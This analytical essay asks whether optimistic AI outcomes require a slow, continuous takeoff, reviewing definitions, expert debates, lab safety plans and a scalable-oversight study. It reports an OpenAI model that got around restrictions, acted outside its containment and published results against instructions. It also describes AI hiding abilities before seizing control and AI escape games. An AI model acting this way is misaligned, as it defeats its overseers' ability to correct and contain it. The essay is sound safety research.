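# Does every optimistic AI scenario depend on a slow, continuous takeoff?

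## What slow, fast, continuous and discontinuous takeoff mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How long takeoff lasts and whether ability rises smoothly or in jumps affect how much warning people get and whether lessons from one AI system still apply to its successor. Researchers were arguing about both questions well before any system came near human-level ability.

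People who expect advanced AI to turn out well tend to give several separate reasons: developers can fix alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) by trial and error, AI systems can help with safety research, and early failures will alert people in time. Several reasons are better than one if they can fail separately, but the claim examined here is that they all need AI ability to rise gradually, so a sudden rise would defeat them together. Whether that is true depends a lot on what "gradually" means, and some writers use "slow" for a takeoff that could be over in a couple of years.

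### Speed and smoothness

Whether a takeoff is slow or fast depends on how much calendar time it takes. Whether it is continuous or discontinuous depends on how AI ability responds to inputs, meaning computing power, data and research effort. In a continuous takeoff, a small increase in inputs always produces a small increase in ability, while in a discontinuous one, some small increase produces a jump. A gradual takeoff is both slow and continuous.

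All four combinations are possible:

- Slow and continuous: each year brings somewhat more computing power and somewhat better systems, and twenty years separate the first machine that matches a competent professional from one that outclasses everybody.
- Fast and continuous: AI systems take over AI research, research effort multiplies within months, and ability climbs along with it, without a jump anywhere.
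- Slow and discontinuous: a new training method turns a mediocre system into a first-rate researcher with hardly any extra computing power, but further improvement has to wait for new chip factories and power stations, and takes decades.
- Fast and discontinuous: researchers find one missing idea, and a system on hardware they already own goes from below human level to far above it in a week.

A takeoff can be both fast and continuous, which is easy to overlook because "continuous" sounds reassuring. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper write that once a laboratory has AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that if those AIs do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though no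 point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

Smooth progress can also produce a large capability step, which is the gap in ability between one generation of AI systems and the next. This can happen if a developer multiplies its inputs a hundredfold between generations. Progress that looks smooth on one measure may also look abrupt on the measures people care about. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same.

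### Three working definitions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and classified it by duration. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. It is hard to tell when a takeoff starts or ends, because neither "human-level" nor "superintelligent" marks a definite point.

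Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, avoided that problem in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" by measuring takeoff by world economic output. On his test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, so either doubling would be extraordinary.

History gives this pattern some support. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. One roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture, though the records for it are sparse. Agriculture was perhaps the largest economic transition before industry, so this history offers little reassurance to anyone who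 expects AI to matter as much as farming did.

A takeoff can also count as slow by Christiano's test and still feel very quick. A short post titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world where AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output is 1, then in the year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, total output goes from 2 to 4, a one-year doubling. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so AI alone nearly doubled the economy over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

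In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed a measure of what AI systems can do. The report is mostly about how many years separate AI that can "readily automate" a fifth of cognitive tasks from AI that can readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to workflows within a year, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the human workers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

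The takeoff period Davidson measures ends about where Bostrom's begins, so a single forecast can be "three years" on Davidson's measure and "under a year" on Bostrom's. People who compare the two figures directly will mistake this for a disagreement.

The definitions can give different results for the same hypothetical history. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2032, and is far beyond any human by November 2032. Regulators and slow factory construction limit its use, so world output keeps growing at 3% a year until 2034. After those limits ease, output grows 19% a year for four years, which doubles it, and in 2039 it doubles again within a single year. This takeoff lasts two years by Davidson's measure and ten months by Bostrom's, which makes it moderate, while under Christiano's test it is slow.

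If the same systems arrive on the same dates, but one of them seizes control in 2033 and rebuilds the world's industry at enormous speed, output doubles within a year with no four-year doubling before it. The takeoff is now "fast" by Christiano's test, although the rise in ability hasn't changed. None of the three results shows whether ability rose smoothly or jumped between 2030 and 2032.

### Why economic output is a poor gauge

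In his report, Davidson defends economic output as a rough guide to AI's effect on the world because it correlates with military power and technological progress. But he distinguishes the takeoff of AI's impact from the takeoff of its capabilities, and warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

Part of the reason is that cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs, such as the materials in a house. In Davidson's growth model, output rises only about fourfold if cognitive labour grows without limit while technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. Ten times as many AI systems might therefore barely show in economic statistics.

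Regulation can also keep advances in AI from speeding up the economy. In the chat transcript Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when design is no longer what delays vaccines. He expects the economy to stay on trend until some system is powerful enough to get around such obstacles. In his main scenario, growth continues at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Even if this is unlikely, it shows a problem with Christiano's test, because an AI that could take over the world would not have to double the economy first, and it might hide its abilities while waiting to act.

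In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suggests tracking physical technology instead. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make per calendar year once AI does all the scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view Cotra describes, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, AI can't greatly speed up its own development until it has automated the physical work too, including chip production, so visible changes come earlier and the whole process takes years. This measure is closer than GDP to what matters for safety, but on the fast view it too would show little until late.

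### From Good to Christiano

The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes in full. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. His argument leaves the speed open. Each round of improvement might take an hour or ten years, depending on how much further improvement a given level of ability makes possible.

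The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff in late 2008 on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also records a second, in-person round in June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started counting. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people contributing many inventions over decades.

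They disagreed about more than speed. In his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task, but he found it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which one machine from one project races past everybody else. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario, in which a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in software architecture and shoots ahead. Hanson still expected fast growth, and Yudkowsky notes Hanson's prediction that an economy with machine intelligence would come to double every month to a year.

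By the time Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, the dispute had shifted to how much the precursors of a powerful AI would matter. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He answered Good's argument in the same way, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they must matter much. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which an hour before it sustained a chain reaction was a pile of uranium that almost could. He also said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

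Christiano replied to the chimpanzee analogy that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of it at once. AI companies, he argued, are selecting for usefulness and will already have made the easy gains. This seems a fair answer, and Astral Codex Ten concluded that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight. But the answer doesn't rule out a similar threshold in AI development that nobody is aiming at. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

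His argument is also mainly about continuity. Even if he is right that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor, that predecessor could be only three weeks old, and relying on it would be very different from relying on one that was three years old.

### The three routes and the claim

Iterative alignment means finding and fixing alignment failures in each generation of systems before building the next. Developers then don't have to get everything right in advance, because they can learn from systems too weak to do irreparable damage.

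AI-assisted safety research means using AI systems to do the research that makes later systems safe. If it works, safety research speeds up as AI improves, so it has some chance of keeping pace.

Warning signs are visible failures, short of catastrophe, that could lead developers or governments to act. The hope is that a serious but survivable incident would prompt precautions that nobody was willing to take beforehand.

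The claim that all three routes stand or fall with takeoff can be put as an argument:

1. Any realistic good outcome from advanced AI comes about through at least one of three routes: iterative alignment, AI-assisted safety research or timely warning signs.
2. Iterative alignment works only if capability steps are small enough for fixes to carry over from one generation to the next, and developers have time to make those fixes.
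3. AI-assisted safety research works only if there is a long enough period in which AI systems are able to help and not yet able to cause a catastrophe.
4. Warning signs work only if a visible failure comes early enough for people to respond.
5. The conditions in premises 2 to 4 hold only if takeoff is gradual, that is, both slow and continuous.
6. So a takeoff that is fast or discontinuous defeats all three routes together.
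7. So every realistic good outcome depends on a gradual takeoff.

If the premises are true, gradual takeoff is a shared precondition, meaning that several routes to a good outcome all need it and would all fail without it. The argument doesn't show that gradual takeoff is sufficient, since people could have decades of smooth progress and still waste them.

The first premise fails if some other path could credibly lead to a good outcome, for instance if alignment turns out to be easy enough to get right on the first attempt. The fifth looks the most doubtful, because it assumes that three different needs all require a takeoff that is both slow and smooth. A six-month takeoff without jumps might still give developers dozens of small steps to learn from, if they can test and fix each system within days, but it would be far too short for a legislature to respond. A sudden jump followed by a ten-year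 plateau would give governments plenty of time to react, provided the jump itself was survivable, but developers could no longer assume that old fixes carry over.

According to Davidson's report, a faster takeoff leaves, other things equal, less time to respond to warnings and less time for alignment work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. That is hard to dispute, but premise 5 requires that the time left be too little, not just less. Showing this requires estimating, for each route, how much time is enough or how small a step is small enough.

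## Where optimists say they rely on gradual progress

Most optimists say openly that they rely on a gradual takeoff, but they don't all need the same thing. Some need AI ability to rise smoothly, and some need it to rise slowly. Others mainly need society to adopt AI slowly, whatever happens in the laboratories.

### What five optimists told AI Impacts

In 2019, researchers at AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic about the safety of advanced AI: Christiano, Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Bergal reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) that all five seemed to reject a discontinuous takeoff. The supporting quotations and references cover everyone but Davis, so his view is less certain.

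Shah was the most explicit. He called slow takeoff "definitely a crux", meaning a question whose answer would change his conclusion. By "slow" he meant continuous, not necessarily slow in calendar time. He would worry if people had an AI twice as capable as a human for a few months and somebody then suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable. He expected the twofold system to lead to a threefold one, and then to a fourfold one.

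He gave four reasons for optimism:

- People will see problems in advance and fix them, because nobody wants to build a misaligned system.
- Many classic arguments for AI risk assume a system whose goal is neatly separate from its knowledge of the world, and he doubted that future AI would look like that.
- Systems about ten times as intelligent as people will probably still use concepts that people understand. This makes them easier to oversee, and they can then take on the problem of aligning much stronger systems.
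- Developers have good reason not to race, since a little more power isn't worth a higher chance of extinction.

Shah considered his reasons for optimism quite weak if takeoff is discontinuous, except for his doubt about the classic arguments for AI risk. The weak ones include iterative alignment, AI-assisted safety research and warning signs. He expected to see problems in advance partly because AI systems would fail in survivable ways before they failed in fatal ones. He came close to conceding that all three routes depend on a continuous takeoff.

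He also estimated about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. If takeoff is discontinuous, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with far less confidence. Taken at face value, these figures imply that he gave a discontinuous takeoff at most one chance in seven, because a higher chance would push his total risk above 10%. If he had thought a discontinuity as likely as not, his total risk would have been at least 35%. Much of his optimism therefore depended on his expectation that takeoff would be continuous.

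The other interviewees relied on assumptions about takeoff in different ways, and sometimes not at all. Gleave saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress, since AI seemed to be advancing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights. But he also expected hundreds of times more people to work on safety as advanced AI came closer. Recruiting and training researchers takes years however small the capability steps are, though some of that time could come before takeoff starts if people see it coming. Hanson wanted most safety work to wait until researchers have concrete designs to study, which is sensible only if enough time remains then.

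Some of the optimists' reasons have no obvious connection to takeoff. Hanson argued that people's losses tend to be bounded when they delegate work to an agent smarter than themselves. Christiano listed several ways the argument for doom could fail, including that there may turn out to be no alignment problem at all, which would make all three routes unnecessary.

A second disagreement was about how developers would respond to problems. Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expect developers who run into a problem to hack around it and redeploy the system. Shah expected them to stop and repair it. He and Christiano said evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their minds. So even in these interviews, the optimism depended both on a gradual takeoff giving people an opportunity to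 fix problems and on people using that opportunity.

AI Impacts interviewed only five people and chose them because they were optimistic. Christiano and Hanson had already argued publicly against a sudden takeoff. The interviews are good evidence that some prominent optimists knowingly relied on continuous progress, but weak evidence about optimists in general.

### Continuity as company policy

In a 2023 statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, OpenAI wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". It reasoned that people and institutions need calendar time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation. But it expected the transition to go quickly in its final stages even if it started slowly, and thought AGI developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical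 moments.

By early 2025, OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from how fast AI progresses to how smoothly it does. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. If it arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing systems to the public helps safety. OpenAI wrote that it used to hold the first view and now holds the second, which is why it uses "iterative deployment".

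OpenAI explicitly assumes that progress will be continuous, but only implies that it will be slow. It considers it an advantage for safety that models have become more useful "steadily over the years", and it wants society to have time to adapt. Yet in the same document, it expects AGI's transformative impact to begin within a few years and eventually make the world more different from today's than today's is from the world of the 1500s.

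MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one researcher's view and not the institute's, calls this doublespeak. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. But predicting that centuries of change will arrive within a few years doesn't make that change safe. The reply suggests that OpenAI may be using "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", but points out that this doesn't fit either, because OpenAI predicts rapid change.

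This criticism seems about half right. OpenAI's predictions don't contradict each other, since a takeoff can be both continuous and fast. But OpenAI also concludes from continuity that it can learn from each system before building the next, and continuity alone doesn't guarantee enough time between systems to do that.

OpenAI cited GPT-2, the language model it initially withheld in 2019 over fears of misuse, as an example of its earlier view that AGI would arrive discontinuously. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, was closely involved in that release and disputes this. He said that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that "none" of this caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

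If Brundage is right, OpenAI's contrast is too simple, because a developer who expects smooth progress can still have good reasons to delay releasing a system for some months. Brundage worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, so the company would keep releasing systems until someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a different objection. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. Capabilities can change a lot from one release to the next even if OpenAI is right that progress is continuous.

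### Smooth but not necessarily slow

Google DeepMind makes the distinction that OpenAI leaves vague. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists the beliefs on which its plan depends, including "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs. The paper allows for some surprises, within limits on their size, frequency and generality, and offers evidence that larger ones are unlikely.

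If approximate continuity holds, DeepMind can test its methods as it goes and catch mistaken assumptions that show up only as capabilities improve. It can also prepare for what the next few increases in scale might plausibly bring, without needing methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system.

Shah and colleagues say their plan assumes nothing about how fast AI progresses in calendar time. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and start a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people very little time to notice and react to problems. They see a significant chance that automated research will cause a large jump in AI capabilities over a short time. They would still count this as continuous progress, because research effort would have jumped too.

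In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, the podcast host Daniel Filan pressed Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, on whether trial and error could work at any speed. They discussed a developer whose safety measures are good enough for the next doubling of research effort, and who has to devise new ones before that doubling is over. Filan asked what happens if these doublings come every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that at that speed, having AI systems do the safety work is "a fairly foundational component" of the plan. He said progress would have to stop if developers couldn't become confident enough in that arrangement.

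DeepMind therefore does not need a slow takeoff, but in a fast, continuous one, iterative alignment works only if AI-assisted safety research also works or somebody can halt development for long enough to catch up. Unless a halt is possible, iterative alignment and AI-assisted research no longer offer separate chances of success, because both fail if the AI assistance fails.

The paper is also narrower than the optimism examined here. It covers technical methods, which Shah and colleagues say need effective governance alongside them. DeepMind does not rely on progress being gradual in calendar time, but we can infer little from that about whether warning signs would lead governments to act.

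Continuity also offers less reassurance if large changes still count as continuous. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected as unsafe the assumption that progress will be continuous. He wrote that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like relatively discontinuous jumps from the outside, and he expected more once AI systems start improving AI systems. He also expected some progress to be technically continuous without feeling continuous in practice.

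A commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors replied under the LessWrong copy of *On Google's Safety Plan* that those jumps were "firmly within our definition of continuity" and that DeepMind intends its approach to handle bigger ones. A release can look abrupt to users even when its developers saw the improvement coming. This is a fair defence of the plan, since the developers have to carry it out. But a continuous takeoff in DeepMind's sense could then include several changes larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the public would see only the releases.

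### Optimists who expect a fast takeoff

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought there was a better than 10% chance that humanity would avoid an AI takeover even if efforts to prevent one hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. In his scenario, developers first get roughly human-level systems that are safe, perhaps because alignment at that level turns out to be easy, or because fairly simple measures are enough, such as training some AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous. Aligned systems then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems might find an alignment method that works for stronger systems, demonstrate the danger in a way that persuades governments, or make computer networks secure enough to contain even very capable AI.

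Karnofsky listed rapid growth in AI power as an objection to this picture. If AI systems quickly become much more powerful than their supervisors, people face a harder alignment problem without first having safe human-level systems to help them. He found this plausible but had seen no reason to put its probability above 50%, which still allows a probability as high as 40%.

Karnofsky expected takeoff to be explosive by historical standards, however, with perhaps only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. Human-level systems could still do a lot of work in those months. It would help if research mainly increased their number, since a huge workforce of human-level AIs seemed to him easier to align than AIs far beyond human ability. His scenario needs the human-level stage to last long enough for AI systems to do useful work, which might take them much less time than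 it would take people. He has also written a success story that assumes a more discontinuous takeoff, so he doesn't treat even continuity as strictly necessary.

In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill linked his optimism about AI to his views on takeoff speed while answering a critic who had called him too relaxed. His best guess was a fairly muted software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software without needing many more chips. He expected that once AI fully automated AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at the then-current rate. Others expect ten years' worth or more. MacAskill said this difference might well explain much of why he was more optimistic than people such as the researcher Carl Shulman.

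The remark is useful because it compares two people, MacAskill and Shulman, who by MacAskill's account share a broad strategy of pursuing many technical and political measures at once. If they disagree about the danger mostly because they disagree about speed, takeoff speed is a crux between them, as MacAskill himself has identified. He gave odds of 10% to 20% to much larger software explosions and said he could change his mind.

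Even the muted version, with three to five years of progress in one year, would bring a new generation of systems every two and a half to four months if developers would otherwise produce one a year. MacAskill called massive acceleration the key challenge and favoured slowing the intelligence explosion down. He put the risk of takeover somewhere between 1% and 10%. His optimism requires takeoff to be less extreme than some people fear, but it does not require takeoff to be slow by ordinary standards.

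### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on slow adoption. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change their habits slowly even when laboratories advance quickly. The essay openly makes this assumption its main argument. The assumption concerns how fast AI spreads through society, which is closer to what Davidson called the takeoff of AI's impact than to the takeoff of its capabilities. The essay recommends building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

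OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) explicitly makes the usefulness of ordinary regulation depend on how fast AI develops and spreads. In one school of thought, AI is a normal technology, so society gets a chance to adapt and conventional public policy should work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity hasn't seen before. OpenAI doesn't expect typical regulation to do much in that case, and suggests that companies work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

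Slow adoption would give hospitals, banks and schools time to adjust, and adoption would stay slow under some kinds of fast capability growth. But slow adoption protects much less against a system that causes harm from inside the laboratory that built it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, which could happen without any outside customer adopting anything. People who rely on slow adoption therefore also have to argue that a very capable system couldn't do much damage before society gave it a role.

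### What the companies changed in 2026

Neither company has withdrawn its statement. OpenAI's page still contrasts a discontinuous world with a continuous one. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, DeepMind's Shah and Farquhar (2026) call the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision.

But OpenAI's leaders have become much less comfortable with the pace. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), predicts "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years, with AI doing more and more of the work of improving AI. He attributes progress mainly to growing computing power, so he may well mean large steps along a continuous path. Either way, he concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become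 common. On the same day in September, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

The company is now asking for ways to control that pace. In another 2026 post, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI systems doing AI research would determine the speed of progress within a few years. They also raised the idea of an international body that could slow development, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their proposal would require laboratories to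 put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

In 2025 OpenAI treated continuity as a fact about AI progress that justified releasing systems and learning from them. By late 2026 its leaders were treating progress in manageable steps as something that laboratories and governments would have to bring about deliberately. This is a change in position, although OpenAI has not withdrawn the 2025 page.

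Shah now emphasizes a different point. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up by default with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. If he is right, a fast takeoff is less dangerous because there may be less to fix. But his team still plans by the calendar, usually three months to five years ahead, according to the transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*. If progress speeds up tenfold, a three-month plan has to cover two and a half years of new capabilities at the earlier pace.

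## Trial and error in alignment: how large a capability step it can survive

Iterative alignment follows the way engineers make most technologies safe, which is to build a version, watch it go wrong and fix it. The loop has six steps:

1. The developer deploys a new system narrowly, for instance to some of its own staff.
2. Somebody notices the system doing something it shouldn't.
3. Researchers work out why.
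4. They change the system's training or the safeguards around it.
5. They test whether the change works.
6. They build the next system using what they learned.

Trial and error in alignment works only if two conditions hold. Failures must appear while people can still recover from them, because no one will be able to diagnose a catastrophic failure afterward. Lessons from one generation of systems must also apply to the next, or developers will have to start over with each new system.

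A large capability step mainly threatens the second condition. According to the short post *takes on takeoff*, the most important reason to worry about discontinuities is that alignment techniques may stop working after a jump. Research done before the jump may not transfer either, and its apparent success may give developers a false sense of security. A large enough step also breaks the first condition. If one generation can't do serious damage and the next can do irreversible damage, no system's failures are both informative and survivable.

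Two equally large capability steps can differ in how much old knowledge they make useless. The post distinguishes two cases. In the first, a model crosses some threshold and behaves very differently, but works much as before on the inside. In the second, a new kind of thinking suddenly starts to work. Some alignment methods might survive the first kind of change because they can rely on whatever stayed the same, but the second kind leaves much less to rely on.

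If the interval between generations is short, the lessons may still be correct but arrive too late. Suppose a flaw takes six weeks to show up, four weeks to diagnose and fix, and two weeks to test. A developer that builds a new system every year has the fix ready long before the next one. A developer that builds one every month has three successors by then, all with the same flaw and each more capable than the last. A failure that was recoverable in the original might not be in the third successor, so the short interval breaks the first condition.

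Whether trial and error works depends on how much capability grows in the time it takes to find and fix a flaw. Small steps don't help much if developers take ten of them before they fix the first flaw.

Developers could also speed up the loop by automating parts of it, but it is unclear whether this would help on balance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the AI research process needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could narrow or widen this gap, since it changes both how much oversight people can achieve and how much they need. Companies may also oversee less than they could, because oversight takes time and money.

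### DeepMind's three limits

Shah and colleagues, whose plan for DeepMind assumes approximate continuity, consider a sudden improvement acceptable within three limits:

- It is not too large. A model shouldn't go from completely unable to do a task to reliably able to do it in a single jump. Smaller jumps carry some risk, but the harms DeepMind worries about most require complex plans, and a system needs to be reliable to carry those out.
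- Such improvements are not too frequent. Surprises should be rare enough that developers can deal with them at reasonable expense. Developers can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but they can't work like that all the time.
- It is not too general. The improvement should affect one narrow ability, so that the system's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Limits on the size and generality of capability jumps make it more likely that developers can recover from a surprising system's failures, and a limit on their frequency gives developers time to finish a round of trial and error before the next surprise. Shah and colleagues report that performance on a task almost never jumps from chance level to above 90% in one round of scaling. They also cite research that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points when computing power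 rose tenfold. This is somewhat reassuring, but 20 points is a wide margin if developers use the prediction to decide which safeguards to build.

The limit on size also seems less reassuring when a developer runs many copies of a model. A system that can complete a harmful plan only once in fifty attempts may still succeed if thousands of copies try. The failed attempts would probably reveal the plan first, provided somebody is monitoring them.

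A bigger problem is that these limits apply only to unexpected gains in capability. If a hundredfold increase in inputs brings exactly the predicted improvement, it breaks none of the three limits, even though the new model could be far more capable than the one the developer learned from. DeepMind argues that developers can prepare for predictable progress. If they can see that a model will soon be able to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, they can strengthen the sandbox beforehand. This is reasonable for dangers they have thought of, but developers can infer little about how a model will misbehave from a forecast of how capable it will be.

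### OpenAI's long-running model

A recent case at OpenAI went through most of the trial-and-error loop. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes it acted outside the environment meant to contain it. It also took sequences of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour.

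OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that looks at the whole course of a session and can pause it, and gave users better ways to see what the model was doing.

OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

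This is fairly good evidence that failures of current systems can appear while they are still recoverable. It also shows how easily lessons can fail to carry over. OpenAI had designed its earlier tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and a more persistent model got past them.

Even here the recovery wasn't complete. The model once published a research result outside the company, despite instructions to report it only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already used it in their own work. The result was a harmless improvement to a method for training small language models. If it had been dangerous information, withdrawing it would have achieved very little.

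The case is much weaker evidence about future systems. OpenAI tested its fixes on the same model that had misbehaved, so we don't yet know whether they will hold for a more capable successor. It also acknowledges that the reruns were imperfect, since the model didn't always attempt the same thing again. A few weeks without a serious incident is also a short time. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted, which would help in judging how short the interval between generations could be before this process stopped working.

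In at least one incident, the model explained to the user and in its written reasoning that it was getting around a safeguard. A model that concealed this would have been harder to catch. A developer could then go through the same loop, see fewer failures, and wrongly conclude that the fix had worked.

### Overseeing a more capable system

Noticing a failure and testing a fix both require an overseer who can tell good behaviour from bad, which becomes harder as the system's capabilities outgrow the overseer's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much harder. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from evading oversight.

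They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as a proxy for general ability. They then estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used that to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger.

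| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others. Success generally falls further as the capability gap grows.

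These estimates already assume that developers divide the gap into the best number of smaller steps. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability for $n$ steps is a product:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

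Here $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the ratings of the overseer and its opponent at the game in step $j$.

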